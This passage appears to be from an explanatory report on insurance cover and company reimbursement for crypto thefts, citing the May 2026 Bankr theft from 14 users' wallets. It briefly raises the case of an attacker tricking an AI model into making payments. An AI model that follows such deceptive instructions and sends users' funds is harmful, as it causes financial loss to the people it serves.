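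Insurance suits large losses better than small ones. If the firm's policy has a $5,000 deductible, it pays nothing towards a $1,000 theft but could cover $35,000 of a $40,000 one. Cover also depends on the cause, because crime policies often treat hacking separately from payments made by someone who was deceived, and may set a lower limit for those payments. An insurer might class a theft with a stolen key as hacking and a payment by a tricked agent as deception, or argue that its deception clause covers only deceived employees. The firm should ask its insurer for written answers on both cases before a theft happens.

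Some companies repay losses before anyone establishes liability. After the theft from 14 of its users' wallets in May 2026, Bankr announced that it would reimburse "any and all lost funds". The Merkle (2026) estimated the loss at $170,000 or more and reported that Bankr had not yet given a date or method for the payments. The promise applied whether the attacker had copied keys or tricked the assistant, a distinction that most of the legal rules depend on. But Bankr made the promise only after the theft, and users still relied on the company being able and willing to pay. A firm choosing a custodian should ask for the same promise in the contract.
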